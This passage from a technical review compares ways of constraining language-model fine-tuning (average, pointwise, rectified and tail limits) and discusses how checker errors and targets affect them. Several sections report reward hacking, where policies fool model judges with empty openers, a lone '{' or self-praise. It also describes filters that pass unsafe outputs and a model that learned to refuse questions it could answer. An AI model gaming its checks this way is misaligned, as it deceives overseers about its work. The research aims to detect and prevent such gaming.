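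They measured refusals on 600 held-out harmful prompts and used a cost model to judge responses to a different safety dataset. GPT-5.1 compared the trained and original models' answers to ordinary instructions, so a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality.

| Training | Refusals of harmful requests | Responses judged harmless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
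| SafeDPO, safest setting | 74.7% | 78.6% | 15.7% |
| Average constraint, loosest | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, middle | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, strictest | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Pointwise constraint | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, κ = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, κ = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

When the model refused nearly all harmful requests, the pointwise constraint lowered the win rate by 5 points and the average constraint lowered it by almost 9. At refusal rates around 70%, the comparison is less clear because the relaxed model had the better win rate, but the average-constrained model gave more harmless responses.

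Even the difference at the strict end is uncertain. In another set of results in the same paper, the strictest average constraint gives 78% harmless responses instead of 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, while the pointwise constraint gives 96%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average constraint may therefore produce very different models from one run to the next. Such variation would be a disadvantage, and it makes a 4-point gap in win rate hard to interpret.

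The evidence on the worst cases is stronger. Hounie and colleagues found that the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with pointwise constraints, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty.

The second experiment used 10,500 requests to an assistant with access to software tools. The right behaviour was to call a tool, ask a follow-up question or explain that no suitable tool was available. Answering directly counted as a hallucination. The constraints required a high probability for the right behaviour and a low probability for a wrong alternative. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the model chooses a behaviour when it should with how often that choice is correct.

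| Model | Constraint | Call a tool | Ask a question | Unable to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Average | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 |
| | Pointwise | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| xLAM-2-1B | Average | 84.1 | 75.8 | 86.2 |
| | Pointwise | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.1 |

Under the average constraint, Llama was good at recognising requests it couldn't fulfil and poor at asking for missing information. Pointwise constraints raised its weakest score by 17 points and lowered its strongest by 8. For xLAM, they raised the weakest score by 5 points and barely lowered the others. Hounie and colleagues do not report testing three separate average constraints, one for each kind of request. That simpler approach might have removed much of the imbalance.

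In the third experiment, a small model ranked ten passages for each search query, exactly one of which was correct. The aim was to rank short passages higher while requiring the correct passage to score above every wrong one by some margin. The measure of relevance was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the correct passage comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on.

A model trained only for relevance scored 0.740 on relevance, and its top three passages averaged 74 tokens. With pointwise constraints, relevance was 0.743 and the top three passages averaged 67 tokens. No model with an average constraint scored above 0.638 on relevance. The model with the strictest average constraint exceeded the required margin on average, but its worst 5% of cases missed it by about 145 points.

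The average constraint had a weakness in this task. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so once the average margin is positive, a model can reach any required average by multiplying all its scores by a constant, which doesn't improve any ranking. A limit on the share of queries with a wrong passage in first place would have been a fairer comparison, although it is harder to train on directly.

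The paper also claims that pointwise constraints gave a better main objective in all three experiments. The tool-calling results don't support this, since the pointwise constraint gave 7.5 and the average constraint gave 7, where lower is better. With the same threshold, any model that meets the pointwise constraint also meets the average one, so the best model under the average constraint must do at least as well on the main objective. The gains in the other two experiments must therefore come from different thresholds or easier optimisation.

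Pointwise constraints are applied to every training sample, but their effect may not carry over to new prompts. On the refusal task with PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, they changed the distribution of losses on training prompts but left it almost identical on test prompts, so the researchers switched to a larger dataset. In another test, on preference pairs, the method ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than an existing preference method, but no more test pairs.

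### Rectifying the cost

Peng and colleagues use reinforcement learning on sampled responses, so they can't attach a multiplier to each response in advance. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero:

E max(c, 0) = 0

The rectified cost is never below zero, so this limit on its average requires every response to be safe, just as a target of 1 does for an indicator. In the opening example, the plain average is −0.2 and the rectified average is 0.75. Markov's inequality also applies to the rectified cost, and it limits the share of responses with a rectified cost of 15 or more to 0.75/15 = 5%, which is the exact share in this example.

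Because the rectified average can't fall below zero, strict feasibility fails and there may be no finite multiplier. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight that can only rise, up to a ceiling:

λ ← min(λ + η·E max(c, 0), λ_max)

The steady rise that *LACONIC* avoids is intentional here. The policy update optimizes only helpfulness on safe responses and (r − λ·c)/(1 + λ) on unsafe ones.

The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF and stepwise alignment, both of which limit the average cost. They used the reward and cost models from training to measure helpfulness, average cost and one of the safety rates. They also used GPT-4 to evaluate safety, mostly on other prompts.

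| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | Stepwise alignment | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
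| | Stepwise alignment | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca results show compensation most clearly. Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, both far below zero, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe compared with 3.9% of RePO's. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two Alpaca baselines were models that other groups had trained and released. On Llama, Peng and colleagues ran all three methods themselves, but RePO also had a much lower average cost, so a tighter limit on average cost might have achieved part of the gain. RePO is also far from making every response safe, since GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of its responses unsafe.

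### Limits on the tail

A developer can also limit the average cost of the worst responses. This quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the measure that Hounie and colleagues used for the worst 5% of violations. For the worst share 1 − q of responses, it is

CVaR_q(c) = the minimum over t of t + E max(c − t, 0)/(1 − q)

The best t is the cost that separates the worst share from the rest. For a fixed t, the formula is an expectation of a rectified feature, so a CVaR limit is an expectation constraint with one extra number, t, to adjust. CVaR equals the average cost at q = 0 and approaches the highest cost as q approaches 1. The table compares the possible limits using the 95 prompts at −1 and the five at +15.

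| Quantity | Value in the example | What a limit of 0 ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.2 | Nothing about the number of harmful responses |
| CVaR for the worst 5% | 15 | At most 5% of responses are harmful |
| Rectified average | 0.75 | No response is harmful |
| Rate of harmful responses | 5% | No response is harmful |

Risk-averse RLHF uses CVaR in the objective instead of in a constraint. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, training maximises the average reward, after the KL penalty, of the worst share α of responses to each prompt:

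maximise the average over prompts of E[G | G ≤ VaR_α(G)]

G is the penalised reward of a response to a given prompt, and VaR_α(G) is the value below which a share α of those rewards fall. Good responses to a prompt can no longer offset bad ones to the same prompt, but the objective still averages over prompts, so a better tail on one prompt can offset a worse tail on another. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method consistently outperformed standard RLHF on its evaluation metrics.

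Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Let Q_π(q) be the cost that a share q of the policy's responses do not exceed. The ideal is for Q_π to be no higher than Q_ref at every q, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires

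∫ w(q)·max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ g, with q from 0 to 1

The weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and putting weight only on the highest values of q corresponds to CVaR.

With equal weights, this constraint counts improvements over the reference model but ignores deteriorations, so a policy can meet it even if its average cost rises. Suppose every reference response has a cost of 0 and g = 10. A policy with a cost of −25 on half its responses and +100 on the other half scores 12.5 and meets the constraint, although its average cost has risen to 37.5. A requirement that the average cost fall by 10 would have ruled this policy out. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the deteriorations vanishing, and say that these typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

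The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with three runs per method. According to the cost model, 93% of responses were safe with Safe RLHF, 97% with CVaR weights and about 96% with three other schemes that emphasise the tail. Equal weights gave 92%, and putting all the weight near a single quantile gave 88%, so the gain came from emphasising the tail, not from using the whole distribution.

The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which its constraint targets. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. A model trained with weights that grow exponentially towards the tail was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini judged this model's response safer 28% of the time and Safe RLHF's safer 20% of the time, and called the rest ties.

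### When an average is the better form

Averages are much easier to measure. If a model fails 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Checking 1,000 prompts separately at that level takes 300,000 responses, whereas 300 responses to different prompts are as informative about the overall rate. Tail measures are in between, since only 50 of every 1,000 responses contribute to the average of the worst 5%. (The section on targets and tolerances deals with the margin for sampling error.)

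Average constraints are also easier to satisfy than pointwise ones. A single harmless request mislabelled as harmful can make a pointwise problem impossible to solve. The multiplier for that request then grows for as long as the model answers it correctly, so training concentrates on the labelling mistakes. Under an average constraint, the mislabelled request has the same weight as any other. Relaxing the pointwise constraints limits the damage, but in the refusal experiment it also sharply lowered the refusal rate, because it allowed violations on genuinely harmful requests.

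Sometimes a requirement is meant to let responses offset one another, as when a token budget allows some to be long if others are short. A proportion, such as half of biographies being about women, can only be expressed as an average over responses. This is still true when the requirement applies to each prompt separately, because the average is then taken over the responses to that prompt.

Averages therefore suit proportions and shared budgets. If the feature is an indicator, they also suit failures that are tolerable at a low rate and equally bad wherever they occur. If failures matter more for some users or topics, and the developer can identify those prompts beforehand, a separate rate limit for each group is simpler than a constraint on every example. Rectified costs and CVaR are more useful when failures vary in severity and nobody can predict which prompts will cause the worst ones.

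Pointwise constraints work best when every example can meet the requirement and has a reliable label, as with clearly harmful requests or a search query with one correct passage. If even one failure in use is unacceptable, training under any of these constraints is not enough, because a language model normally gives every possible response some probability. The developer then also needs to check each response before the user receives it.

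## Choosing the features

Training under a constraint controls the average of a feature, so it controls the behaviour that matters to the developer only as far as the feature measures that behaviour. To turn "don't help people commit crimes" into a number, the developer has to decide what counts as help, build a checker that applies this definition to any response, and choose a cut-off if the checker returns a score instead of a yes or no. The developer can lose part of the requirement at each step.

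*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) defines a response as unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's purpose. This definition is easy to apply, but it gives an answer about poisons the same label whether a toxicologist or a poisoner asked. Checkers also make errors. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, one reply was that nobody can do so without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model from Safe RLHF rated this harmless reply unsafe, probably because it mentions lock-picking.

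The cut-off also affects the measured rate of a feature. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses language models as judges to score responses from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. It sets the cut-off for each judge and task so that it flags 5% of honest responses. With such a feature, a model that never cheats has a measured cheating rate of about 5%.

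### Rules, classifiers, judges and learned scores

A rule-based check is a program, such as one that counts tokens or compares an answer with a key. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to output a label directly. A model judge is a general language model that applies written criteria, often after reasoning in text. Learned reward and cost models, as in Case 3, give graded scores.

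The clearest comparisons of these checks come from mathematics, where researchers know the right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checks, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests several of them in training. The error rates below come from different test sets, so they show typical patterns but can't be used to rank the checks.

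| Feature | Errors on mathematics answers | Cost | Gaming in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Accepts almost no wrong answers, rejects about 14% of correct ones | Negligible | Possible where the rule tests only part of the requirement |
| Classifier | Rejects 22% of correct answers, on cases that a rule had rejected | One short pass of a model | None in one training experiment |
| Model judge | Accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, rejects 16.2% of correct ones | Highest, if the judge reasons in text | Frequent, often with empty phrases |
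| Learned reward model | Accepts 2.0% of wrong answers, rejects 39.2% of correct ones | One pass, plus human comparisons beforehand | In one case, accuracy fell from 71% to 31% |

Rules fail when correct responses vary in form. A checker may reject 90° when the answer key gives 0.5π, and Huang and colleagues found that such errors became more frequent as models became stronger. They therefore had a small model recheck the answers that the rule rejected. This raised the average benchmark score after training from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. A rule can also accept wrong responses because it tests too little. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that found wrong programs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark.

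Judges do best on clear-cut cases. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged cheating once on the unambiguous problems and, as far as the researchers knew, missed none. But accuracy on a small sample can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, and 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

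Cost models learned from comparisons can also misclassify safe responses as unsafe. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so Pandit and colleagues argue that training to rank responses can push a safe one into the unsafe range. A model could avoid this by ranking all the safe responses below zero. But in their test on 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 as safe, while people confirmed at least 714 as safe. Dai and colleagues had found far fewer errors on their own data. Pandit and colleagues' figure may overstate the problem, because they built the test set, with jailbreaks and role-play, and were promoting a rival cost model.

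A feature can also come from inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes take little compute to run and may detect something that the text doesn't show. But training changes the activations as well as the text, so a probe that was accurate before training can become inaccurate. Training against a probe's output can also change the activations it responds to without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

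### What classifier errors do to a rate

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and 2% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate), and the model gives a harmful response 1% of the time. The measured rate is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0090 + 0.0198 = 2.88%

More than two thirds of the flagged responses are harmless. If the model stopped misbehaving altogether, the classifier would still flag 2% of its responses, so the model could meet a measured limit of 1% only if its outputs shifted towards ones that the classifier wrongly flags less often.

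Under such a limit the multiplier keeps rising, and training rewards the model more for avoiding words and topics that cause false alarms than for becoming safer. Eliminating every harmful response would lower the measured rate by 0.88 percentage points, while halving the false-positive rate would lower it by 0.99. The model may therefore stop discussing chemistry or locks.

Missed cases cause the opposite problem when the constraint sets a minimum. If a classifier recognises only 90% of refusals and never mistakes anything else for one, a model that refuses every harmful request has a measured refusal rate of 90% and can't reach a target of 99%.

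Random errors do less damage in a reward than in a constraint, where false alarms count in full against the limit. Methods such as GRPO subtract the average score, so a constant rate of false alarms cancels out. Gupta and Joshi cite a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

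### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation. With s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and p for the measured rate,

true rate = (p − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the example, the correction gives a true rate of 0.0088/0.88 = 1%, so a developer who wants a true rate of at most 1% should set the measured limit at 2.88%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, assuming that s and f differ. If they are equal, the classifier flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

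The correction fails once training changes the outputs, because s and f are averages over the responses on which somebody measured them. The table keeps the measured rate at 2.88% and varies the error rates:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True rate of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 45% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 45% | 1% | 4.3% |

If the sensitivity on new outputs fell to 2% and the false-positive rate stayed at 2%, the measured rate would be 2% whatever the model did, so every model would pass.

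Error rates do vary this much between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Gemma 4 31B to grade answers to biology questions. The difference s − f was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one case, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A change of style alone can also change the error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that when responses were rewritten as stories, the share of unsafe responses that a safety judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points.

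The developer therefore has to label fresh outputs as training proceeds. Rare behaviours require many labels, because if 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten harmful ones from which to estimate the checker's sensitivity. Another option is to keep retraining the checker on the current policy's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this, but calls the robustness of judges under sustained optimisation an open problem.

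### How training finds the errors

Training favours any response that the checker accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge degenerated into producing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge marked these as correct, even though it had a reference solution for comparison.

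A more accurate checker isn't always harder to game. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge and raised the share of correct answers it recognised on hard cases from 49% to 62%. Training with the original judge had produced no visible gaming, but the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned one, and its reward rose more than GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers justified.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this by exposure, the expected number of responses per training step in which the policy produces a pattern and the judge accepts it. If 2% of 256 responses contain a pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3. In the 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a judge, the first pattern to increase sharply always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The same fine-tuned judge was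 more accurate than the original judge (97.9% against 93.3%), yet it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Lyu and colleagues planted these patterns in the policy's earlier training data because the policy almost never produced them unaided. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first than about how often exploitation arises naturally.

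*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a flawed judge, which gave a bonus whenever a response had an irrelevant property, such as praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training without a bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Models began exploiting the bonus sooner when the property already tended to accompany good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words around step 116, and one for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, around step 478.

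Gaming can also leave responses fluent and partly correct. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model came to begin with "Unfortunately", though many were truthful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which scores rise while quality falls.

### Why a limit is safer than a reward

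A reward for low harm scores encourages every further reduction, including reductions that come from the checker's errors. A limit stops affecting training once the policy stays within it without a penalty, because the multiplier then falls to zero. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) makes a related argument for requiring a threshold on harmlessness instead of maximising it, since users may gain little from higher scores. Pandit and colleagues get a similar effect with a fixed penalty on only the part of the average cost above the limit.

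The protection is incomplete. If the task reward raises the average to the limit, the multiplier settles above zero and the pressure continues. If false alarms alone exceed the limit, as in the 1% example, the pressure never stops and the constraint acts like a reward.

Optimizing the task reward can also exploit a safety feature's errors. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, sampled responses to adversarial prompts, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and returned the one with the highest reward. They used a second classifier to find unsafe responses that had passed the filter. With the published reward model from Safe RLHF, these made up 9.1% of returned responses at one sample per prompt and 13.4% at 256. The filter did not change, but with more samples the highest-scoring response was more often one that it had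 wrongly passed. With a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8%. The experiment selected among finished responses, but training a policy on the same two scores creates the same incentive.

### Missing features

Training can worsen anything that no feature measures. A limit on refusals doesn't ensure helpfulness, because a model can meet it with useless answers that aren't refusals, such as the reply to the novelist. A developer who limits refusals therefore also needs a measure of helpfulness, either in the reward or as a second constraint.

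A feature can also be too coarse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. After training with a strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states (such as Yugoslavia) that it had known before. It still answered questions about present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

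Twelve of the 750 training questions caused most of this loss. They were about former states, and the model had answered them correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of the answers. Yue and Vance then copied the verdicts of a more lenient version of the judge and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The refusal rate on new questions about former states was 5% when they accepted all twelve and 90% when they rejected all twelve.

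The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know", so a limit on either would have missed it. A separate refusal rate for each kind of question would have shown it, but only if somebody had thought to treat former states as a category. Removing the judge helped more. When the reward depended on agreement with the majority of the untrained model's own answers, Llama lost only 11% of these capitals.

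### Overlapping and conflicting features

Adding features can close such gaps, but new features may duplicate existing ones. If two harm classifiers always give the same verdict and have limits of 1% and 2%, only the 1% limit matters. If both limits are 1%, the policy depends only on the sum of the two multipliers, so neither multiplier alone measures how much its limit worsens the training objective. With fixed penalty weights, the duplicate would penalize the same harm twice.

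Extra judges also add less protection than one would expect from their number. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together were worth about two independent votes. When Yue and Vance replaced their judge with a majority vote of five, the vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve crucial answers, and the two models they trained lost 85% and 95% of the category.

Classifier errors can create conflicts between otherwise compatible requirements. For example, the Safe RLHF cost model rated as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". If a developer used this model to limit harm and also required refusals to give reasons, the two requirements would conflict, because giving a reason like this one can raise the measured harm. Computing every feature on a sample of the reference model's outputs before training can expose such conflicts,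 because it shows which features tend to rise and fall together.

### The mix of prompts

An average also depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose a model refuses 1% of ordinary harmless requests and 30% of harmless medical ones. If medical requests make up 2% of the training prompts, the overall refusal rate is 1.58%, which is within a limit of 2%. If they make up 10% of requests after deployment, the rate rises to 3.9%, although the model behaves as before. A developer who knows how common each kind of request is after deployment can correct for this by giving each medical prompt about five times its original weight in training, but reweighting can't correct for kinds of requests that were absent from training.

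*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the difficulty of judging harm varies by category, so a change in the mix of topics can also alter the checker's s and f, even if the true rate of harm stays the same.

Hard prompts also make gaming more likely. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the difficulty of the mathematics problems. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded response in its group. GRPO then gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem.

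### Learning a constraint from examples

Instead of specifying a feature, a developer can try to infer one from people who already respect the requirement. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a cost function whose average stays within a limit when experts act. They alternate two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while its average cost stays within the limit.
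2. Change the cost function so that the policies found so far cost more, while the experts' average cost stays within the limit.

Suppose faster deliveries earn more reward, but expert couriers take a shortcut through a park on only 10% of trips. The first policy always takes the shortcut and earns more reward than the experts, so the second step raises the cost of the shortcut. If the average cost per trip is limited to 0.1, a cost of 1 per shortcut allows the policy to take it on at most 10% of trips, the same rate as the experts.

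Gaurav and colleagues prove that the ideal version converges to the experts' behaviour if only one policy earns the experts' reward. Their practical version simplifies the second step and loses this guarantee, though they report that it still converged in tests on simulated tasks and highway driving.

The method needs a known reward, which is a serious obstacle for language models because there is no agreed formula for the value of a good answer. Without a known reward, nobody can tell whether the couriers avoid the park because of a rule or because they gain nothing from speed. The learned cost also has no natural unit. A cost of 2 per shortcut with a limit of 0.2 describes the same behaviour as a cost of 1 with a limit of 0.1, so the limit is harder to interpret than a 2% refusal rate.

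Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning the reward and the constraints together from good and bad examples, and expressing the constraints in ordinary language. They tested this on a small text-based navigation task with danger zones. They report fewer violations when the zones changed, and none when they used the learned constraints to fine-tune BERT, a small language model.

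Choosing features is much harder for open-ended conversation, as one of their illustrations shows. In the bad example, an assistant names Berlin as the capital of France and calls the user an idiot. In the good example, it names Paris and is polite. The pair doesn't determine whether the constraint concerns facts, manners or both. To separate them, somebody has to supply a rude but correct answer and a polite but wrong one, and decide which is acceptable.

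## Choosing targets and tolerances

A constraint on a feature needs a target. A token count can take its target from a budget, but a learned score has no natural stopping point, and responses can get worse while it keeps rising. An early experiment, first released in 2023, tried to measure where training should stop.

### Proxy points

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) define a proxy point as the value beyond which raising a score lowers true quality. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two scores. METEOR measures how closely the line matches a human-written one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier finds the same intent, such as asking a question, in both lines, and 0 otherwise.

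The experiment measured true quality as the average of six automatic measures, three for overlap with the human line and three for length and variety. These measures were chosen to fall when a model is trained too much on either score, not to imitate human ratings. The experiment therefore shows how to look for proxy points, but not where human ratings of the text would have peaked.

They found the targets in four steps:

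1. Train models on METEOR alone, without a KL penalty, and record both scores and the quality throughout.
2. Do the same with the intent score.
3. Fit a surface that predicts quality from the two scores, leaving out regions with few measurements.
4. Use the highest point of the surface as the pair of targets.

The highest point had a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. This pair differed from the values at which quality peaked in the separate runs, because the two scores are correlated. Training a model on METEOR alone also changes its intent score, so the best METEOR value in that run is the best only for the intent scores that accompanied it. Targets that accounted for the correlation also gave better results in training than the two separate peaks.

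Moskovitz and colleagues then trained models to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while keeping both average scores equal to their targets. This is the least-drift problem from the section on Lagrange multipliers, with two equality constraints, so training lowered an average score if it rose above its target. A second version required only that each average score be at least its target.

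Both versions achieved higher quality than training with fixed weights and a KL penalty. The comparison was fair in the number of preliminary runs, since choosing the best fixed weights took ten, as did finding the proxy points. The equality version finished slightly ahead, perhaps because the intent score drifted above its target in the other version. When training lasted three times as long, quality was also more stable with equality constraints than with fixed weights.

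A third version kept the usual reward and set the proxy points as upper limits. It did worse than the other two constrained versions, probably because the reward and the limits pushed the same scores in opposite directions and made training unstable.

Setting both targets 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Setting them 10% too high also reduced quality, because training raised the scores past the point where they were useful and gave too little weight to keeping the model close to GPT-2. The higher targets may have been unreachable, in which case training would have kept pushing the scores up throughout.

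Ten preliminary runs and a final one take about 1.4 million training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this to 256,000 by searching for the targets within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method. Here it keeps three pairs of targets, replaces the worst with a new guess on the other side of the remaining two, and trains the model towards the new pair. The search performed well but sometimes stopped at a local maximum. They caution that few pairs were achievable in this problem, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good one.

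All these methods require measuring true quality during training. This experiment used the same six measures to find the targets and to evaluate the finished models, so the results don't show an improvement on any measure not used in the search.

### What has changed since

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as a single setting increases the optimization pressure on a proxy score. If true reward has risen and then fallen by more than noise would explain, more pressure won't restore it. The theorem doesn't cover searches over several targets at once, and Moskovitz and colleagues found more than one peak in such a search.

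Other methods limit the optimisation without setting a target for each score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes budgets for KL divergence, rewards that flatten at high values, and early warning signs inside the network that developers can use to decide when to stop training. These methods are useful when the proxy point is unknown, but developers still have to choose the KL budget.

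Independent measurements are still necessary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may begin to fall while the proxy is still improving, so waiting for the proxy to level off can be too late. It recommends using a source of evidence that the optimisation can't influence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still lists when it is safe to optimise a proxy among the field's open problems.

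### Permissible rates, relative gains and pilot runs

A proxy point is the right kind of target when a higher score would be better if the score were perfect. Many requirements instead limit something undesirable. For these, if the feature is an indicator, the developer can simply state a permissible rate, as in the experiments of Roy and colleagues. But even a clear limit may be too strict for any useful model to meet.

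Before choosing a limit, the developer can train a pilot model without the constraint and measure the feature. If the pilot model refuses 1.2% of harmless requests, a limit of 2% will have no effect because the model already meets it. A limit of 0.5% will have an effect, but one just below 1.2% will barely change the model's behavior.

For learned scores, the target can be a gain over the reference model, as in the Case 3 experiments that required safety gains of 3 to 9 points. This avoids the arbitrary zero point that Dai and colleagues had to fix with safety labels. Latham and Moharrami point out that comparisons don't fix the zero point for any prompt, so the scores would fit the comparisons equally well if 10 were added to every score on medical prompts and 5 subtracted from every score on legal ones. Such shifts change the average score but not the gain over the reference model, because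 they change both models' scores equally.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a gain in score corresponds to a preference rate. People choose the higher-scoring of two responses 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point, and 88% of the time when they differ by two. But the same gain can leave one model safe and another dangerous if they started from different scores. If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, the required score also changes each round.

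Latham and Moharrami set their helpfulness target as a share of the possible gain. They took about 74,000 prompts with two candidate responses each and maximised safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness. The reference policy scored −0.887 on helpfulness, and always choosing the more helpful candidate would have scored about −0.545. They required 70% of the gain between these two scores, which put the minimum at −0.647. The trained policy fell short of the minimum by 0.0006 on the training prompts but exceeded it on the test prompts, where it scored −0.629.

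A threshold set at any share of the possible gain below 100% is achievable by construction, at least according to the estimated scores. Such a threshold does not come from any outside standard of welfare. If both candidates for most prompts were poor, the results would still be poor at 70% of the possible gain.

### How narrow a band can be

Even a well-chosen target is only as useful as the measurements that show whether the model meets it. If n independent responses each show a behaviour with probability p, the standard error of the measured rate is

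SE = √(p·(1 − p)/n)

If a feature appears in 1% of responses, estimating that rate from 512 responses gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes about 9,900 responses, because halving the error requires four times as many responses.

Suppose a developer wants a behaviour to appear in between 0.9% and 1.1% of responses and measures the rate on 512 responses. The measured rate falls within this band only if exactly five responses show the behaviour. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% will produce exactly five about 18% of the time, so it will fail the check about 82% of the time.

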